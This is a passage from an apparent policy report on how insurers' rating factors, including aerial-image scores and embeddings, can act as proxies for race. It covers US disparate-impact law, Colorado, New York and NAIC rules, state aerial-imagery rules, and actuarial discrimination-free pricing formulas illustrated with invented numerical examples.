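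| Expensive car, discount on all claims | No | Probably for income; for race only if adding race weakens the prediction | Only if the discount reflects a guess about race | Yes, and hard to justify |
| Window bars, surcharge for theft | No | No if the bars track burglary equally well in every group; otherwise yes | Yes if race fills in for missing burglary records | Yes; burglary records may be a fairer substitute |
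| Sparse trees, surcharge for sewer backup | No, although the original redlining was intentional | No for the effect of runoff; yes for any part that adding race removes | Same split | Yes; justification depends on the evidence about runoff |

A definition based on intent covers none of the four cases, while disparate impact flags all of them. The two definitions in between can distinguish the roof from a proxy for race, but an analyst needs data on race to apply them. Neither accounts for how a district came to have few trees.

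### Whether prediction makes a factor fair

At the NCOIL meeting, both sides accepted that prices should follow risk. Laura Foggan, a lawyer who outlined existing law for the committee, argued that accurate prices help insurers keep low-risk customers, reward customers for taking care, and make insurers less likely to fail. Birnbaum supported risk-based pricing but pointed out that some insurers also use scores unrelated to risk, such as estimates of a customer's long-term value to the company. Foggan replied that the law already forbids factors with no actuarial justification.

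Prince and Nat Shapo, a former director of the Illinois insurance department, disagreed about whether it matters why a factor predicts losses. Prince argued that unless someone asks whether a factor's predictive value comes from a protected class, an algorithm could use a trait that has no connection with losses once race is taken into account. Shapo, who spoke after him, called that question a slippery slope. He said that insurers neither know nor care about their customers' race, and that a factor works if it predicts losses. But an insurer that knew nothing about its customers' race could still use the window bars in the water-damage example, and race would be the only reason they predicted losses. Shapo's point about motive is a good defence against a charge of intentional discrimination, but it does not answer Prince's argument.

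Birnbaum and Lawrence Powell, who directs an insurance research centre at the University of Alabama, disagreed about accuracy. Birnbaum claimed that adding race to the model as a control, to remove each factor's correlation with it, makes risk-based pricing more accurate. Powell called this false, because the control takes information out of the price. They were partly talking about different things. Adding race does give a better estimate of what each factor contributes by itself, as Birnbaum said. But the insurer cannot then charge by race, and a price without race or its stand-ins predicts less well. In the water-damage example, the insurer would charge everyone $150, although houses with bars cost $167 on average. Prince conceded that some accuracy may be lost, but argued that legislatures had already accepted that loss when they banned race as a rating factor.

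George Keiser, a North Dakota legislator, objected that with enough customers, almost any factor will show a statistically significant correlation with race, so a rule based on correlation would put the whole rating plan under suspicion. Prince and Schwarcz's definition avoids this problem because it depends on where a factor's predictive power comes from. But it has a similar weakness, because in a large enough data set, adding race to the model will change almost every weight a little. A regulator who adopted the definition's "at least in part" wording would have to specify how large a part matters.

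Shapo and Foggan wanted to leave exceptions to legislatures, which can weigh a factor's social harm and ban it by name. Shapo also thought that existing bans on discrimination "based on" race already cover deliberate proxies. Birnbaum asked what a ban on using race achieves if an insurer may use a perfect substitute. Prince and Schwarcz argue that removing the obvious proxies only leads software to use less obvious ones. Legislatures cannot ban a proxy by name, as they can ZIP codes, if it is an unnamed number in an embedding.

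Powell also doubted that there was a problem to solve. He cited a Missouri insurance department analysis in which neighbourhoods with larger minority populations paid less for car insurance relative to their losses. This is useful evidence against the charge that insurers overprice those neighbourhoods, but it doesn't show whether race contributed to the predictions, since a price can match losses exactly and still depend on a guess about race.

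The critics also argue that past exclusion may have made the losses themselves higher. Schwarcz writes that people need home and car insurance to get ahead, so charging disadvantaged groups more can entrench existing inequalities even when the price is accurate. Powell proposed reducing unequal losses, for example by replacing dangerous junctions with roundabouts, and leaving prices alone. For the district with few trees, that would mean planting trees and enlarging the drains, and residents would keep paying the surcharge until that work was done.

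Controlling for race does not help the critics here, because the runoff part of the surcharge remains. They would need a disparate-impact claim, a ban on the factor, or some way of sharing the cost with other customers. Better statistics will not settle who should pay for a risk that discrimination helped to create, because that is a moral question.

### Home insurance under the Fair Housing Act

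State insurance law generally allows no claim for disparate impact, as Prince and Schwarcz note. The main exception is federal. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in housing and related activities by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin. In a disparate-impact case under the Act, the burden of proof shifts between the parties:

1. The challenger must show that a practice has a disproportionate effect on a protected group.
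2. The insurer must then show that the practice serves a legitimate, non-discriminatory purpose.
3. The challenger can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose.

Howard gave the NCOIL committee a version that is kinder to insurers, in which the alternative must also cost less.

Under these steps, the $40 gap from worn roofs would be enough to begin a challenge. The insurer would cite its hail losses in response, and the challenger might propose an inspection before any surcharge, or a prompt refund after repairs. An insurer that used an embedding would have more trouble with the second step, because it would have to justify using numbers when nobody can say what they represent. The challenger could also propose the obvious alternative of using a few named features, such as roof condition, if these predicted claims nearly as well.

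Schwarcz proposes changing the second step for insurance so that a factor would count as legitimate if it still predicts claims after controlling for prohibited characteristics. In the invented example, the roofs would pass and the window bars would fail. The change would bring the law close to Prince and Schwarcz's definition, but someone would still have to collect the data on race.

The industry wants an exemption for all risk-based pricing, partly on the basis of the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. Under the Act, a state insurance law overrides a conflicting federal law that is not specifically about insurance. The industry argues that if state law tells insurers to match prices to expected losses, they cannot be punished under federal law for doing so. Shapo also objected that insurers would face two standards for every factor and would find risk much harder to manage. In a lawsuit against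 the federal rule, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) argued that its members set prices without regard to race and would have to start collecting data on protected characteristics to comply. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2023), a federal court in Washington, D.C., rejected NAMIC's arguments that the rule conflicted with the Act. NAMIC responded that the rule would turn insurance into "an agent of political policymaking".

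The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Act, adopted that rule in 2013. Two years later, the Supreme Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* that the Act allows disparate-impact claims (HUD, 2026). A 2020 revision included new language on state insurance laws, but a court in Massachusetts blocked it before it took effect. HUD reinstated the 2013 version in 2023.

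Insurers had also challenged the rule in Illinois, in a case that began in 2013. The court first sent the rule back to HUD to give insurance further thought. In March 2024 Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer (2024) ruled for HUD. Bloomberg Law's *HUD Disparate-Impact Rule for Homeowners Insurance Held Valid* (2024) reports that the court held the reinstated rule was not arbitrary, although it has no exemption for risk-based practices. The insurers appealed. Bott (2025), in *7th Circ. Mulls Preemption Of HUD's Disparate-Impact Rule*, reports that at the January 2025 hearing one judge found it odd to attack the whole rule when the conflict with state law would require "a 50-state survey to adjudicate". It is unclear whether the appeals court has since ruled. The Washington and Illinois decisions both concern whether HUD's rule is valid, and neither finds that a particular insurer's prices broke the law.

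HUD reversed its position on January 14, 2026, when it proposed to delete the rule and leave disparate impact to the courts. It cited a 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability and *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. In an August supplementary notice, HUD (2026) still described the deletion as a proposal. HUD appears not to have finalized it by early December 2026, in which case the 2023 rule remains in force.

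Deleting the rule would not abolish the claim, because the Supreme Court found it in the Act itself. HUD acknowledges that its proposal changes nobody's rights or obligations. Homeowners could still sue, but they would have to rely on court decisions for the details of the three steps and would probably not have HUD's support. Some states may step in. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026), fourteen state attorneys general stated in guidance issued in September 2026 that federal and state civil-rights protections remain enforceable in housing and other areas, and promised to keep enforcing them.

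## What insurance rules say about neighbourhoods and images

State insurance law mostly treats a neighbourhood as an ordinary rating variable. Its limits on using location grew out of the fight against redlining and deal mainly with refusing cover. The rules on photographs are newer, and most apply when an insurer ends a policy, not when it sets a price. Colorado has gone furthest in requiring insurers to test their models for racial effects, but its regulation does not cover home insurance.

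### Territory and redlining

Territory is a lawful rating variable because losses differ from place to place. Hailstorms, burglaries and blocked sewers are more common in some districts than in others, and builders charge more for repairs in some places. The traditional test for unfair discrimination requires prices to follow expected losses, so charging the same price in a flood-prone valley and on a dry hill could fail it. Avraham and colleagues found that outright bans on rating by territory are rare.

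More often, the rules restrict redlining. The NAIC's model Unfair Trade Practices Act, which many states have followed in their own laws, forbids insurers from refusing, cancelling or limiting property cover solely because of the property's location, unless the decision rests on sound underwriting and actuarial principles and on actual or expected losses. An insurer therefore cannot turn away a whole district because of its reputation. It can still charge more there if the district's loss figures support the price, because the clause applies to refusing or limiting cover, while prices fall under the general ban on unfair discrimination.

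The word "solely" narrows the clause further. Suppose an insurer declines every house whose image score falls below a cut-off, and most of those houses are in one district. Location was not the only reason for the refusals, and it may not be recorded as a reason in the insurer's files.

California restricts the use of location more directly, but only in car insurance. Section 1861.02 of its Insurance Code, which voters enacted as Proposition 103 in 1988, requires insurers to base car premiums on the driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience, "in decreasing order of importance". Any other factor ranks below these three, and insurers can use it only if the insurance commissioner has adopted it and it has a substantial relationship to the risk of loss. The commissioner's regulations put an area's claim frequency and severity in this last group, so a driver's address must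 count for less than each of the first three factors. California has no such ranking for home insurance, and one would be harder to write because a house's exposure to fire, wind and flood depends so heavily on its location.

Insurers are also replacing territories with scores for individual properties, especially for wildfire. According to the NAIC's *Affordability and Availability of Homeowners Insurance Playbook* (2026), a draft guide for regulators, insurers used to rely on a standard fire-protection class based on the distance to fire stations and water, which regulators could review fairly easily. Vendors now sell proprietary scores that account for vegetation, slope and wind, and insurers use satellite and aerial images to judge how easily a particular house would burn. A regulator reviewing a rating plan that uses such a score may have to approve prices from a "black box", with no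 common benchmark for comparison. With territories, a regulator can at least see on a map which neighbourhoods pay more.

### Colorado's definition of unfair discrimination

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) directly covers data and models. Legislators said they passed it because external data vary greatly in accuracy, some models lack a sufficient rationale, and using such data and models may make insurance less available and less affordable for protected groups.

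Colorado's codified statute, *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (Colorado General Assembly, 2021), contains two bans. The first forbids unfair discrimination in any insurance practice, including pricing, on the basis of religion, disability, race, colour, ethnic or national origin, sex, sexual orientation, or gender identity or expression. The second forbids insurers to use external consumer data, or models that use such data, in a way that unfairly discriminates on any of those grounds, "pursuant to rules adopted by the commissioner". Income is not on the list, so the law would apply to a discount for an expensive car in the driveway only if the discount harmed one of the listed groups.

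The law's definition of unfair discrimination includes any use of external data or a model that meets three conditions:

1. The data or the model has a correlation with a protected characteristic.
2. Its use results in a disproportionately negative outcome for the group concerned.
3. That outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs.

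None of the conditions in Colorado's definition requires intent, whereas many states prohibit only the intentional use of proxy variables, according to the American Academy of Actuaries. A correlation of any strength satisfies the first condition, so nearly every rating variable will satisfy it in a large enough portfolio. The second condition resembles disparate impact. *Insurers Need to Do Their Homework*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, describes the definition as a response to industry concerns. The third condition is the one that protects insurers, because it allows them to charge a group more where its losses are higher.

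The protection the statute gives depends on what it requires insurers to compare. In the earlier invented example, group A paid $40 more than group B because of worn roofs, and its hail losses were also $40 higher, so the roof surcharge passes. Group A also paid about $5 more for water damage because of window bars, while its water losses were $100 higher. If the law compares a group's prices with its losses, the surcharge for bars passes easily, although the bars are a proxy under both Prince and Schwarcz's definition and the actuarial one. If it compares the surcharge for a feature with the losses that feature explains, the surcharge for bars fails, because the bars explain no losses. The statute does not define "reasonable correlation", and the words could support either reading.

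### What counts as external data

The statute defines external consumer data as a source that an insurer uses to supplement traditional underwriting or other practices, or to establish "lifestyle indicators". Its examples include credit scores, social media habits, purchasing habits, home ownership, education, occupation, court records and "locations". Photographs are not among them, but the list is open-ended. A street photograph that an insurer obtains from an outside company and adds to the application form would seem to fit the general definition, as would the satellite-trained embeddings of Holvoet and colleagues, which need only a pair of coordinates.

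An insurer might argue that it need not test a roof score, because the law does not require testing of "traditional underwriting practices" unless they are included in the testing of a model that also uses external data. Insurers have inspected roofs and drawn territories for generations, and an insurer could describe a roof score as an inspection done from the air. The argument is weaker for an embedding, which traditional inspectors never produced. The commissioner could settle the question, since the law allows further definitions for each line of insurance, but has not done so for home insurance.

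The statute does not require insurers to ask customers about their race. It also makes the documents that insurers give the regulator confidential, exempt from open-records requests and inadmissible in private lawsuits. The commissioner may still publish aggregated or de-identified data and use the documents in enforcement. A homeowner who suspected that an image embedding had raised the price because of race could not get the insurer's test results from the regulator.

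### The regulation for life, car and health insurers

The statute leaves the details to rules for each type of insurance. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* applies to individual life insurance, private car insurance and health benefit plans. The regulation covered only life insurers when it took effect in November 2023, and the Division extended it to the other two from October 15, 2025. It does not cover home insurers, who remain subject to the statute, including its general ban on unfair discrimination, but have no regulation on how to demonstrate compliance.

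Insurers covered by the rule must set up a system to check whether their external data and models could lead to unfair discrimination "with respect to race". The board or one of its committees must oversee the system. Each insurer must keep an inventory of its data sources and models, with version numbers and stated purposes, explain material changes, and monitor its models for performance drift. It must also give customers enough information to take meaningful action after an adverse decision. An insurer that buys a model from a vendor is still responsible for meeting these requirements, though the vendor may send documents directly to the regulator.

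The inventory may be the most useful of these duties for image pricing, because a version record would let an examiner match a test result to the encoder that produced it. The vendor rule would also matter, because insurers often get their encoders and roof scores from other companies.

The rule covers only race, which leaves out most of the characteristics listed in the statute. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) reported that a May 2025 proposal would have extended the rule to religion, sex, disability and the other listed characteristics. The Division kept the limitation to race in the adopted text.

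### The draft test for life insurance

The regulation refers to quantitative testing but does not specify a test. The closest thing to a specified test is in the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, which covers life insurance. *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Division released the draft for informal comment in September 2023 and that the American Council of Life Insurers presented an alternative in June 2024.

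Under the draft, an insurer first estimates each applicant's race or ethnicity with BIFSG, a method that uses first name, surname and address. The categories are Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and White. The insurer then runs two comparisons with White applicants:

- For approvals, a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, estimates the difference in approval rates for each group. The insurer must test further if the difference has a p-value below 0.05 and is at least five percentage points.
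- For prices, a linear regression estimates the difference in premium per $1,000 of cover. The insurer must test further if the p-value is below 0.05 and the premium is at least 5% above the average for all policies.

Both regressions may control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. A difference that these factors explain does not count against the insurer.

If a difference passes both thresholds, the insurer looks for the variables responsible. It fits a model of its own approvals or premiums with every external and traditional variable, then fits it again with estimated race and ethnicity added. If the weight on any external variable changes by any amount, that variable and any model that uses it count as unfairly discriminatory under the draft. The insurer must take immediate steps to correct the problem.

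Comparing weights before and after adding race is close to what Prince and Schwarcz propose, but their test is whether a variable still predicts losses once race is in the model, while the draft's test is whether it still predicts the price. If the insurer calculates its price entirely from the recorded variables, those variables already explain the price completely, so adding race explains nothing more.

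To see the consequences, suppose an auditor applies the draft's price test to the two invented home features. For simplicity, assume the auditor knows every customer's group.

| | Worn roof, hail | Window bars, water damage |
|---|---|---|
| Average price, group A / group B | $180 / $140 | $152 / $148 |
| Gap as a share of the overall average price | 25% | 3% |
| Further testing under the draft | Yes | No |
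| Surcharge in a model of prices, before / after adding group | $200 / $200 | $24 / $24 |
| Surcharge in a model of claim costs, before / after adding group | $200 / $200 | $24 / $0 |

The roofs pass the draft's test, which is the right result. The test doesn't apply to the bars because the price gap is below 5%. The bars would pass anyway, since the $24 surcharge is the same whether or not the model of prices includes the group. Only the model of claim costs shows that the bars were a proxy for group membership.

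The draft's test could also flag a variable that is not a proxy for race. A linear regression will not exactly fit a premium formed by multiplying rating factors. If the errors correlate with race, adding race to the regression will change some of the weights, and under the draft any change is enough to flag a variable. An embedding of 32 numbers would give 32 weights to compare, none of which has a meaning that could help an analyst tell a real problem from a poor fit. The variable step makes more sense for approvals in which an underwriter used judgement or unrecorded facts, because race might then explain decisions that the recorded variables do not.

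The statute and Regulation 10-1-1 both list "locations" as external data, but the draft's list omits them. An insurer might therefore include location in the regressions without having to treat a change in its weight as a violation.

### Rules that Colorado has not finished

Colorado appears not to have adopted quantitative testing rules for life, car or health insurers as of early December 2026. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing their quantitative testing in the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, because the Division had not yet adopted a testing regulation. The Division expected later reports to include the description, but it amended the bulletin again on June 10, 2026. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the waiver now covers life, car and health insurers and lasts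 until the Division adopts testing rules for each.

The delay weakens the rest of the regulation because insurers must correct unfair discrimination that they detect through the Division's testing requirements, and the Division has not yet set any. Insurers must still maintain their inventories and oversight committees.

A newer Colorado law does not appear to fill the gap for home insurance. In 2026 the state replaced its general AI law with *SB26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which covers automated systems used in important decisions about people. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the new law drops the earlier law's duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and its requirements for risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments. The law firm adds that insurers subject to section 10-3-1104.9 count as complying with the new law.

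Home insurers are subject to that section, though no regulation under it covers them. Read literally, the new law would be satisfied because they are subject to an older law, even though the older law does not yet make them test anything. Someone could dispute this reading, because the bill's summary exempts specified entities only "to the extent the entities comply with other legal obligations". The state's law department is still working out the details. In October, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce responded to an interim draft of the rules, which had an effective date of January 1, 2027. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules*, Crenshaw (2026) objected to provisions that would make companies name their data sources and disclose a person's final score, both of which would be useful for a homeowner priced from a photograph to know.

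### New York and the NAIC

New York's guidance covers more lines of insurance than Colorado's rules but is less prescriptive. The state's Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024, on the use of external data and artificial intelligence in underwriting and pricing. The letter is addressed to insurers generally, so it covers home insurance. It interprets existing law and does not cover claims handling.

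The department expects an insurer to assess whether its use of such data or systems has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class. If it does, the insurer should look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and then for a less discriminatory variable or method that would meet the same business need. These steps resemble a disparate-impact case under the Fair Housing Act, except that the insurer applies them to its own model before anyone sues. The letter suggests several statistical measures but sets no numerical threshold like the 5% in Colorado's draft. This gives an insurer more freedom to choose a test that suits an embedding, or one that its model will pass.

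The NAIC's model bulletin on artificial intelligence, adopted in December 2023, is broader and looser still. It applies to insurers' AI systems in all lines, from marketing to claims, and takes effect in a state when that state's regulator issues it. Insurers should have a written programme for managing these systems, including those they buy from vendors. The bulletin encourages insurers to test for errors, bias and potential unfair discrimination, but it does not prescribe a test or require them to estimate race. According to the Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog (2026), written by lawyers for policyholders, more than half of the states have adopted the bulletin or something substantially similar. The Casualty Actuarial Society describes Colorado's regulation as more prescriptive, with stronger enforcement.

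Many home insurers fall within the bulletin's scope. The same blog cites a 2023 NAIC survey in which more than 70% of home insurers were using, developing or exploring AI and machine learning, and nearly half reported using them in underwriting. The current share is probably higher.

The NAIC is also developing a questionnaire for examiners, called the AI evaluation tool. Monitaur, which sells AI-governance software, says the tool has four exhibits for insurers to complete. It also describes a pilot and a nationwide rollout planned for November 2026. It is unclear whether the rollout went ahead on time. A separate NAIC group, set up in 2024, has been working on how regulators should supervise the vendors that supply data and models, but it does not appear to have produced a binding standard. Until there is one, a state regulator will usually have to reach an encoder's developer through the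 insurer that uses the encoder.

### Rules for aerial images

The rules written specifically for images arose instead from homeowners' complaints that insurers had dropped them because of pictures that were old, blurred or wrong. Legislative analyses of California's AB 1559, a bill on images in home insurance, give several examples. A San Francisco resident lost cover because a photograph taken just after a rainstorm showed water on the roof, and the insurer kept to its decision despite a roofer's report that the roof was sound. A homeowner in Monterey County received a nonrenewal notice based on pictures of the house next door. In another case, an insurer mistook shadows for "hanging tree limbs".

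Vermont's is the most relevant of the recent bulletins because it mentions pricing. *Use of Aerial Imagery by Property & Casualty Insurers* (Vermont Department of Financial Regulation, 2026), also known as Bulletin 241, notes that insurers have used aerial images to give a property a roof score "and then used that score in pricing the premium". It quotes the state's ban on unfair discrimination between customers "of the same class and equal risk". However, its detailed guidelines are for insurers using aerial images "in underwriting or claims handling". Its rule against relying on images more than 24 months old extends to any decision with an important effect on the consumer, which could include a large price increase. Its procedures for disputing an image deal with nonrenewals, cancellations and claims.

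According to PropertyCasualty360's summary of Bulletin 2026-01 from Kentucky's insurance department, insurers may not cancel or decline to renew a policy, or deny a claim, based on satellite images alone. They may rely on drone or aircraft images if these carry a date within the last twelve months and are clear enough for a person to see the conditions that break the insurer's guidelines. A written summary must identify those conditions.

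Tennessee's insurance department told insurers in an April 2026 bulletin not to rely on aerial images alone and to keep them available for customers who ask, according to Insurance Journal's *Another State, Tennessee, Warns Insurers About the Proper Use of Drone Images* (2026). The bulletin treats denying a claim solely because of an unclear image as an unfair claims practice, but it sets no age limit for images. Alabama and West Virginia had issued similar bulletins in 2025.

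Indiana and Georgia have passed statutes on aerial images, both in effect since July 1, 2026. The Indiana General Assembly's *Indiana Aerial Image Law* (2026) applies when an aerial image is the sole reason for not renewing a policy. The owner gets at least 60 days to repair the defects, and the insurer must then offer renewal unless it has an unrelated reason to refuse. In Georgia, an insurer that cancels or does not renew a policy because of aerial or satellite images must supply recent, date-stamped copies and allow at least 60 days to fix the problem, according to the Georgia Senate Press Office's *President Pro Tempore Larry Walker III Highlights Consumer Protections* (2026). This protection is for owner-occupied homes, according to AAIS's *Compliance Alerts* (2026).

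California's bill would have set the tightest age limit, 180 days. The Assembly passed it 77 to 0 in May, and a Senate committee approved it in June (CalMatters, *AB 1559*, 2026). The insurance commissioner sponsored the bill, but *Commissioner Lara advances major consumer protection package to Governor's desk* (California Department of Insurance, 2026) does not list it among the ten sponsored bills that had reached the governor by September. It appears to have stalled, like a nearly identical bill the year before.

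| State | Decisions covered | Age limit for images | Cosmetic damage | Notice | Ways to dispute | Required test for protected characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont (bulletin) | Mainly underwriting and claims | 24 months in most cases | Not enough for nonrenewal | Best practice when an image leads to nonrenewal or cancellation | See images, submit evidence, correct the record | None |
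| Kentucky (bulletin) | Cancellation, nonrenewal, claim denial | 12 months for drone or aircraft images | Not enough by itself | Written summary of the conditions | See images; insurer may have to confirm the problem independently | None |
| Tennessee (bulletin) | Nonrenewal and claims | No fixed limit | No specific rule reported | Images available on request | See the evidence after a complaint | None |
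| Indiana (statute) | Nonrenewal based solely on aerial images | 24 months | No specific rule | Notice explains how to request images | Appeal; at least 60 days to repair | None |
| Georgia (statute) | Cancellation and nonrenewal | Recent and date-stamped | No specific rule reported | Copies of the images | Contest the images; at least 60 days to fix problems | None |
| California AB 1559 (not enacted) | Cancellation, nonrenewal, reduced cover | 180 days unless verified more recently | No specific rule | Yearly notice; image included with the decision | Dispute the image, request an inspection, prove repairs | None |

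All six rules apply to images taken from above. Indiana's definition is narrower than most because it covers images from an "airborne platform", which may leave out satellites. None of the six would cover street-level photographs like those in the Quebec City study.

### Accuracy and demographic content

The table suggests that image rules mostly address whether a picture is accurate, and not what it reveals about the people who live there. An insurer that takes a sharp aerial photograph of a house today, reads the condition of the roof correctly and sends the owner a copy would have little trouble with any of the rules on age, clarity or disclosure. An embedding made from the picture could still carry information about race. Requiring clearer and more recent pictures might even help an encoder pick up this information, although nobody seems to have tested this.

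Accuracy rules give some protection against discrimination. If a roof-scoring program mistakes shadows for holes more often on narrow streets, and one racial group is more likely to live there, correcting the mistakes also reduces the disparity. Vermont's reference to equal risk would apply directly, since two equally sound roofs should not produce different prices. Kentucky's requirement that a person be able to see the defect should also stop an insurer from dropping a customer because of an unexplained embedding. But neither state requires the insurer to explain each part of a premium in this way.

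The hypothesis describes insurance regulation as a whole less well. Carrier Management treats the image bulletins as specific applications of the NAIC's broader bulletin, under which insurers should also consider bias. Kentucky's regulator explicitly refers insurers that use AI to interpret images to its own AI bulletin. New York's circular letter and Colorado's statute address demographic effects directly. A home insurer pricing with an image embedding in New York would have good reason to test it for racial effects before deployment. In Colorado, the insurer would face the statutory ban but have no official method for showing that it had complied.

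Colorado's separate rules for wildfire models fit the hypothesis better. They came from a 2025 law, HB 25-1182, which followed doubts about the accuracy of wildfire scores. Hall & Evans's *New Wildfire and Catastrophe Risk Model Transparency Requirements* reports that the state's insurance commissioner, Michael Conway, was sceptical of the scores from the model most home insurers used. A regulation in force since October 1, 2026 requires home insurers to have a written process for appeals against wildfire scores, classifications and discounts, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Sets New Standard for Wildfire Transparency*.

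California's bill treats a model's development and its use differently. After Verisk, a data company that compiles aerial images, opposed the earlier version, the bill's author added an exception for old images used to develop certain catastrophe and wildfire models. A committee analysis stressed that insurers could not feed outdated pictures into the finished model when making decisions about a home, unless someone had verified them. That distinction makes sense for accuracy, because a model can learn from an old picture of a roof that burned, but insurers need a current picture to make a decision about a roof today. It is less helpful for detecting proxies, because an encoder can learn associations with race from its training images and apply them to a current photograph.

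Appeals have a similar limitation. An owner can send in a roofer's report to prove that a stain is harmless, or show that the insurer photographed the wrong house, but one photograph and one premium aren't enough to show that the price depends on race. That requires data on many customers, including some information about their race, which the appeal procedures don't give to individual homeowners.

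## Why leaving a characteristic out may not remove its effect

Insurers usually leave a forbidden characteristic out of the pricing model, but it can still affect prices through other inputs, as it did through the window bars in the earlier water-damage example. Actuaries have worked out where this effect enters a price and when leaving the characteristic out is enough to prevent it.

### Three prices for the same customer

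*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) defines three prices. Let x be all the information about a customer that the insurer may lawfully use, including the embedding Z, if any, and let d be the customer's protected characteristic.

The best-estimate price is the expected claim cost given both:

μ(x, d) = E[Y | x, d]

This is the most accurate of the three, and it uses the protected characteristic openly.

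The unaware price is the expected cost given the permitted inputs only. It equals an average of the best-estimate prices:

μ(x) = E[Y | x] = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

The sum runs over the possible values of d, and P(d | x) is the share of customers with inputs x who have characteristic d. The inference enters through these shares, although a GLM fitted without D never calculates them separately. The GLM estimates the average claims of customers with inputs x, and that average already reflects these shares.

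The discrimination-free price replaces the shares with a single set of weights, P*, which is the same for everyone:

h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P*(d)

P* is usually set to each group's share of the whole portfolio. A customer's roof or building age can still change the price through μ(x, d), but no longer by making one value of d more likely.

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented health insurance portfolio in which gender is the protected characteristic and women make up 45% of it. The figures are claims per person per year.

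| | Women | Men | Share who are women | Unaware price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 85% | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 30% | 0.176 | 0.184 |

Among women, smokers claim 13% more often than non-smokers, and among men 5% more often. Yet the unaware price, which leaves out sex, is 30% higher for smokers. This exceeds the effect of smoking for either sex because most smokers are women, who claim more often than men whether or not they smoke. The discrimination-free price is 9% higher for smokers.

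The researchers also simulated 100,000 health policies in which only women aged 20 to 40 had birth-related claims and about 80% of smokers were women. When they trained a neural network with gender as an input, smoking correctly had no effect on its predictions of these claims. When they trained the network without gender, it predicted more birth-related claims for smokers.

Leaving out a characteristic can make a lawful risk factor look less important than it is, as well as more important. When Lindholm and colleagues assumed that most smokers were men, the unaware price for smokers fell below the discrimination-free price, because men's lower costs offset part of the added cost of smoking.

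### Two explanations for the same prices

Suppose a photograph shows whether a house has a flat roof (Z = 1) or a pitched roof (Z = 0), and half of the insured houses have flat roofs. Groups A (D = 1) and B (D = 0) are equal in size, but group A owns 80% of the flat-roofed houses and 20% of the pitched-roofed houses. The insurer uses Z to price water damage and leaves out D.

In world one, the cost depends only on the group. Houses in group A cost $200 a year to insure and houses in group B cost $100, for a reason the insurer has not recorded. In world two, the cost depends only on the roof. Flat-roofed houses cost $180 a year and other houses cost $120, whoever owns them.

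The unaware price for a flat roof in world one is 0.8 × $200 + 0.2 × $100 = $180. For a pitched roof it is 0.2 × $200 + 0.8 × $100 = $120. The prices in world two are the same.

| | World one: only the group matters | World two: only the roof matters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost with a flat roof, group A / group B | $200 / $100 | $180 / $180 |
| Expected cost with a pitched roof, group A / group B | $200 / $100 | $120 / $120 |
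| Unaware price, flat / pitched | $180 / $120 | $180 / $120 |
| Average unaware price, group A / group B | $168 / $132 | $168 / $132 |
| Discrimination-free price, flat / pitched | $150 / $150 | $180 / $120 |
| Average discrimination-free price, group A / group B | $150 / $150 | $168 / $132 |

The discrimination-free price excludes the $60 flat-roof surcharge in world one, where the whole surcharge comes from using the roof to infer the customer's group, but keeps it in world two, where flat roofs leak more.

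Even with every premium, the average claims for each kind of roof, and a perfect record of which group owns which houses, an examiner could not tell which of the two worlds the insurer was in. In both, a probe that predicted the group from the roof would be right 80% of the time, and the groups' average prices would differ by $36.

Claims sorted by both roof and group would show whether group matters among houses with the same roof. If flat-roofed houses cost the insurer $200 in group A and $100 in group B, it does. If they cost $180 in both, it does not. When there are many inputs, an analyst with such data can make the same comparison by regression.

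Average claims by group alone would also distinguish these two worlds, because they are $200 and $100 in world one and $168 and $132 in world two. But comparing group averages does not always work. Suppose group A costs $190 with a flat roof and $80 with a pitched roof, while group B costs $140 with a flat roof and $130 with a pitched roof. The average claims for each kind of roof and for each group are then the same as in world two, although the two groups' costs differ under either kind of roof.

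### When leaving it out works

The unaware price equals the discrimination-free price in two situations.

One is when knowing D does not change the predicted cost once the insurer knows the permitted inputs. The two groups then have the same best-estimate price, so averaging their prices gives that price whatever the weights. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) states this condition as the independence of Y and D given X. World two meets it, as did the worn roofs in the earlier hail example.

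The other case is when D is independent of the permitted inputs. Group membership may then have a large effect on costs, but those inputs don't help predict which group a customer belongs to. If group A owned half of the flat-roofed houses in world one, the unaware price would be $150 for every house. The two prices match in this case as long as P* is each group's share of the portfolio.

Independence from the protected characteristic is unlikely when an insurer uses photographs, because it has to hold for all the permitted inputs taken together, including everything in the image that is related to who lives there. It also depends on the insurer's customers, so the same encoder could meet the condition in one portfolio and fail it in another.

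Adding more information about houses can reduce the group's effect on prices or increase it. Records of old pipes might explain why group A's costs are higher, so that knowing the group would no longer improve the cost estimate. A more detailed photograph might instead identify the group more accurately. If 99% of flat-roofed houses belonged to group A, and 99% of the others to group B, the unaware prices in world one would be $199 for flat-roofed houses and $101 for the others, almost the same as if the insurer priced by group. Lindholm and colleagues make the general point that the unaware price should be close to the best-estimate price when the permitted inputs almost determine D.

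### Embeddings of facts the insurer already has

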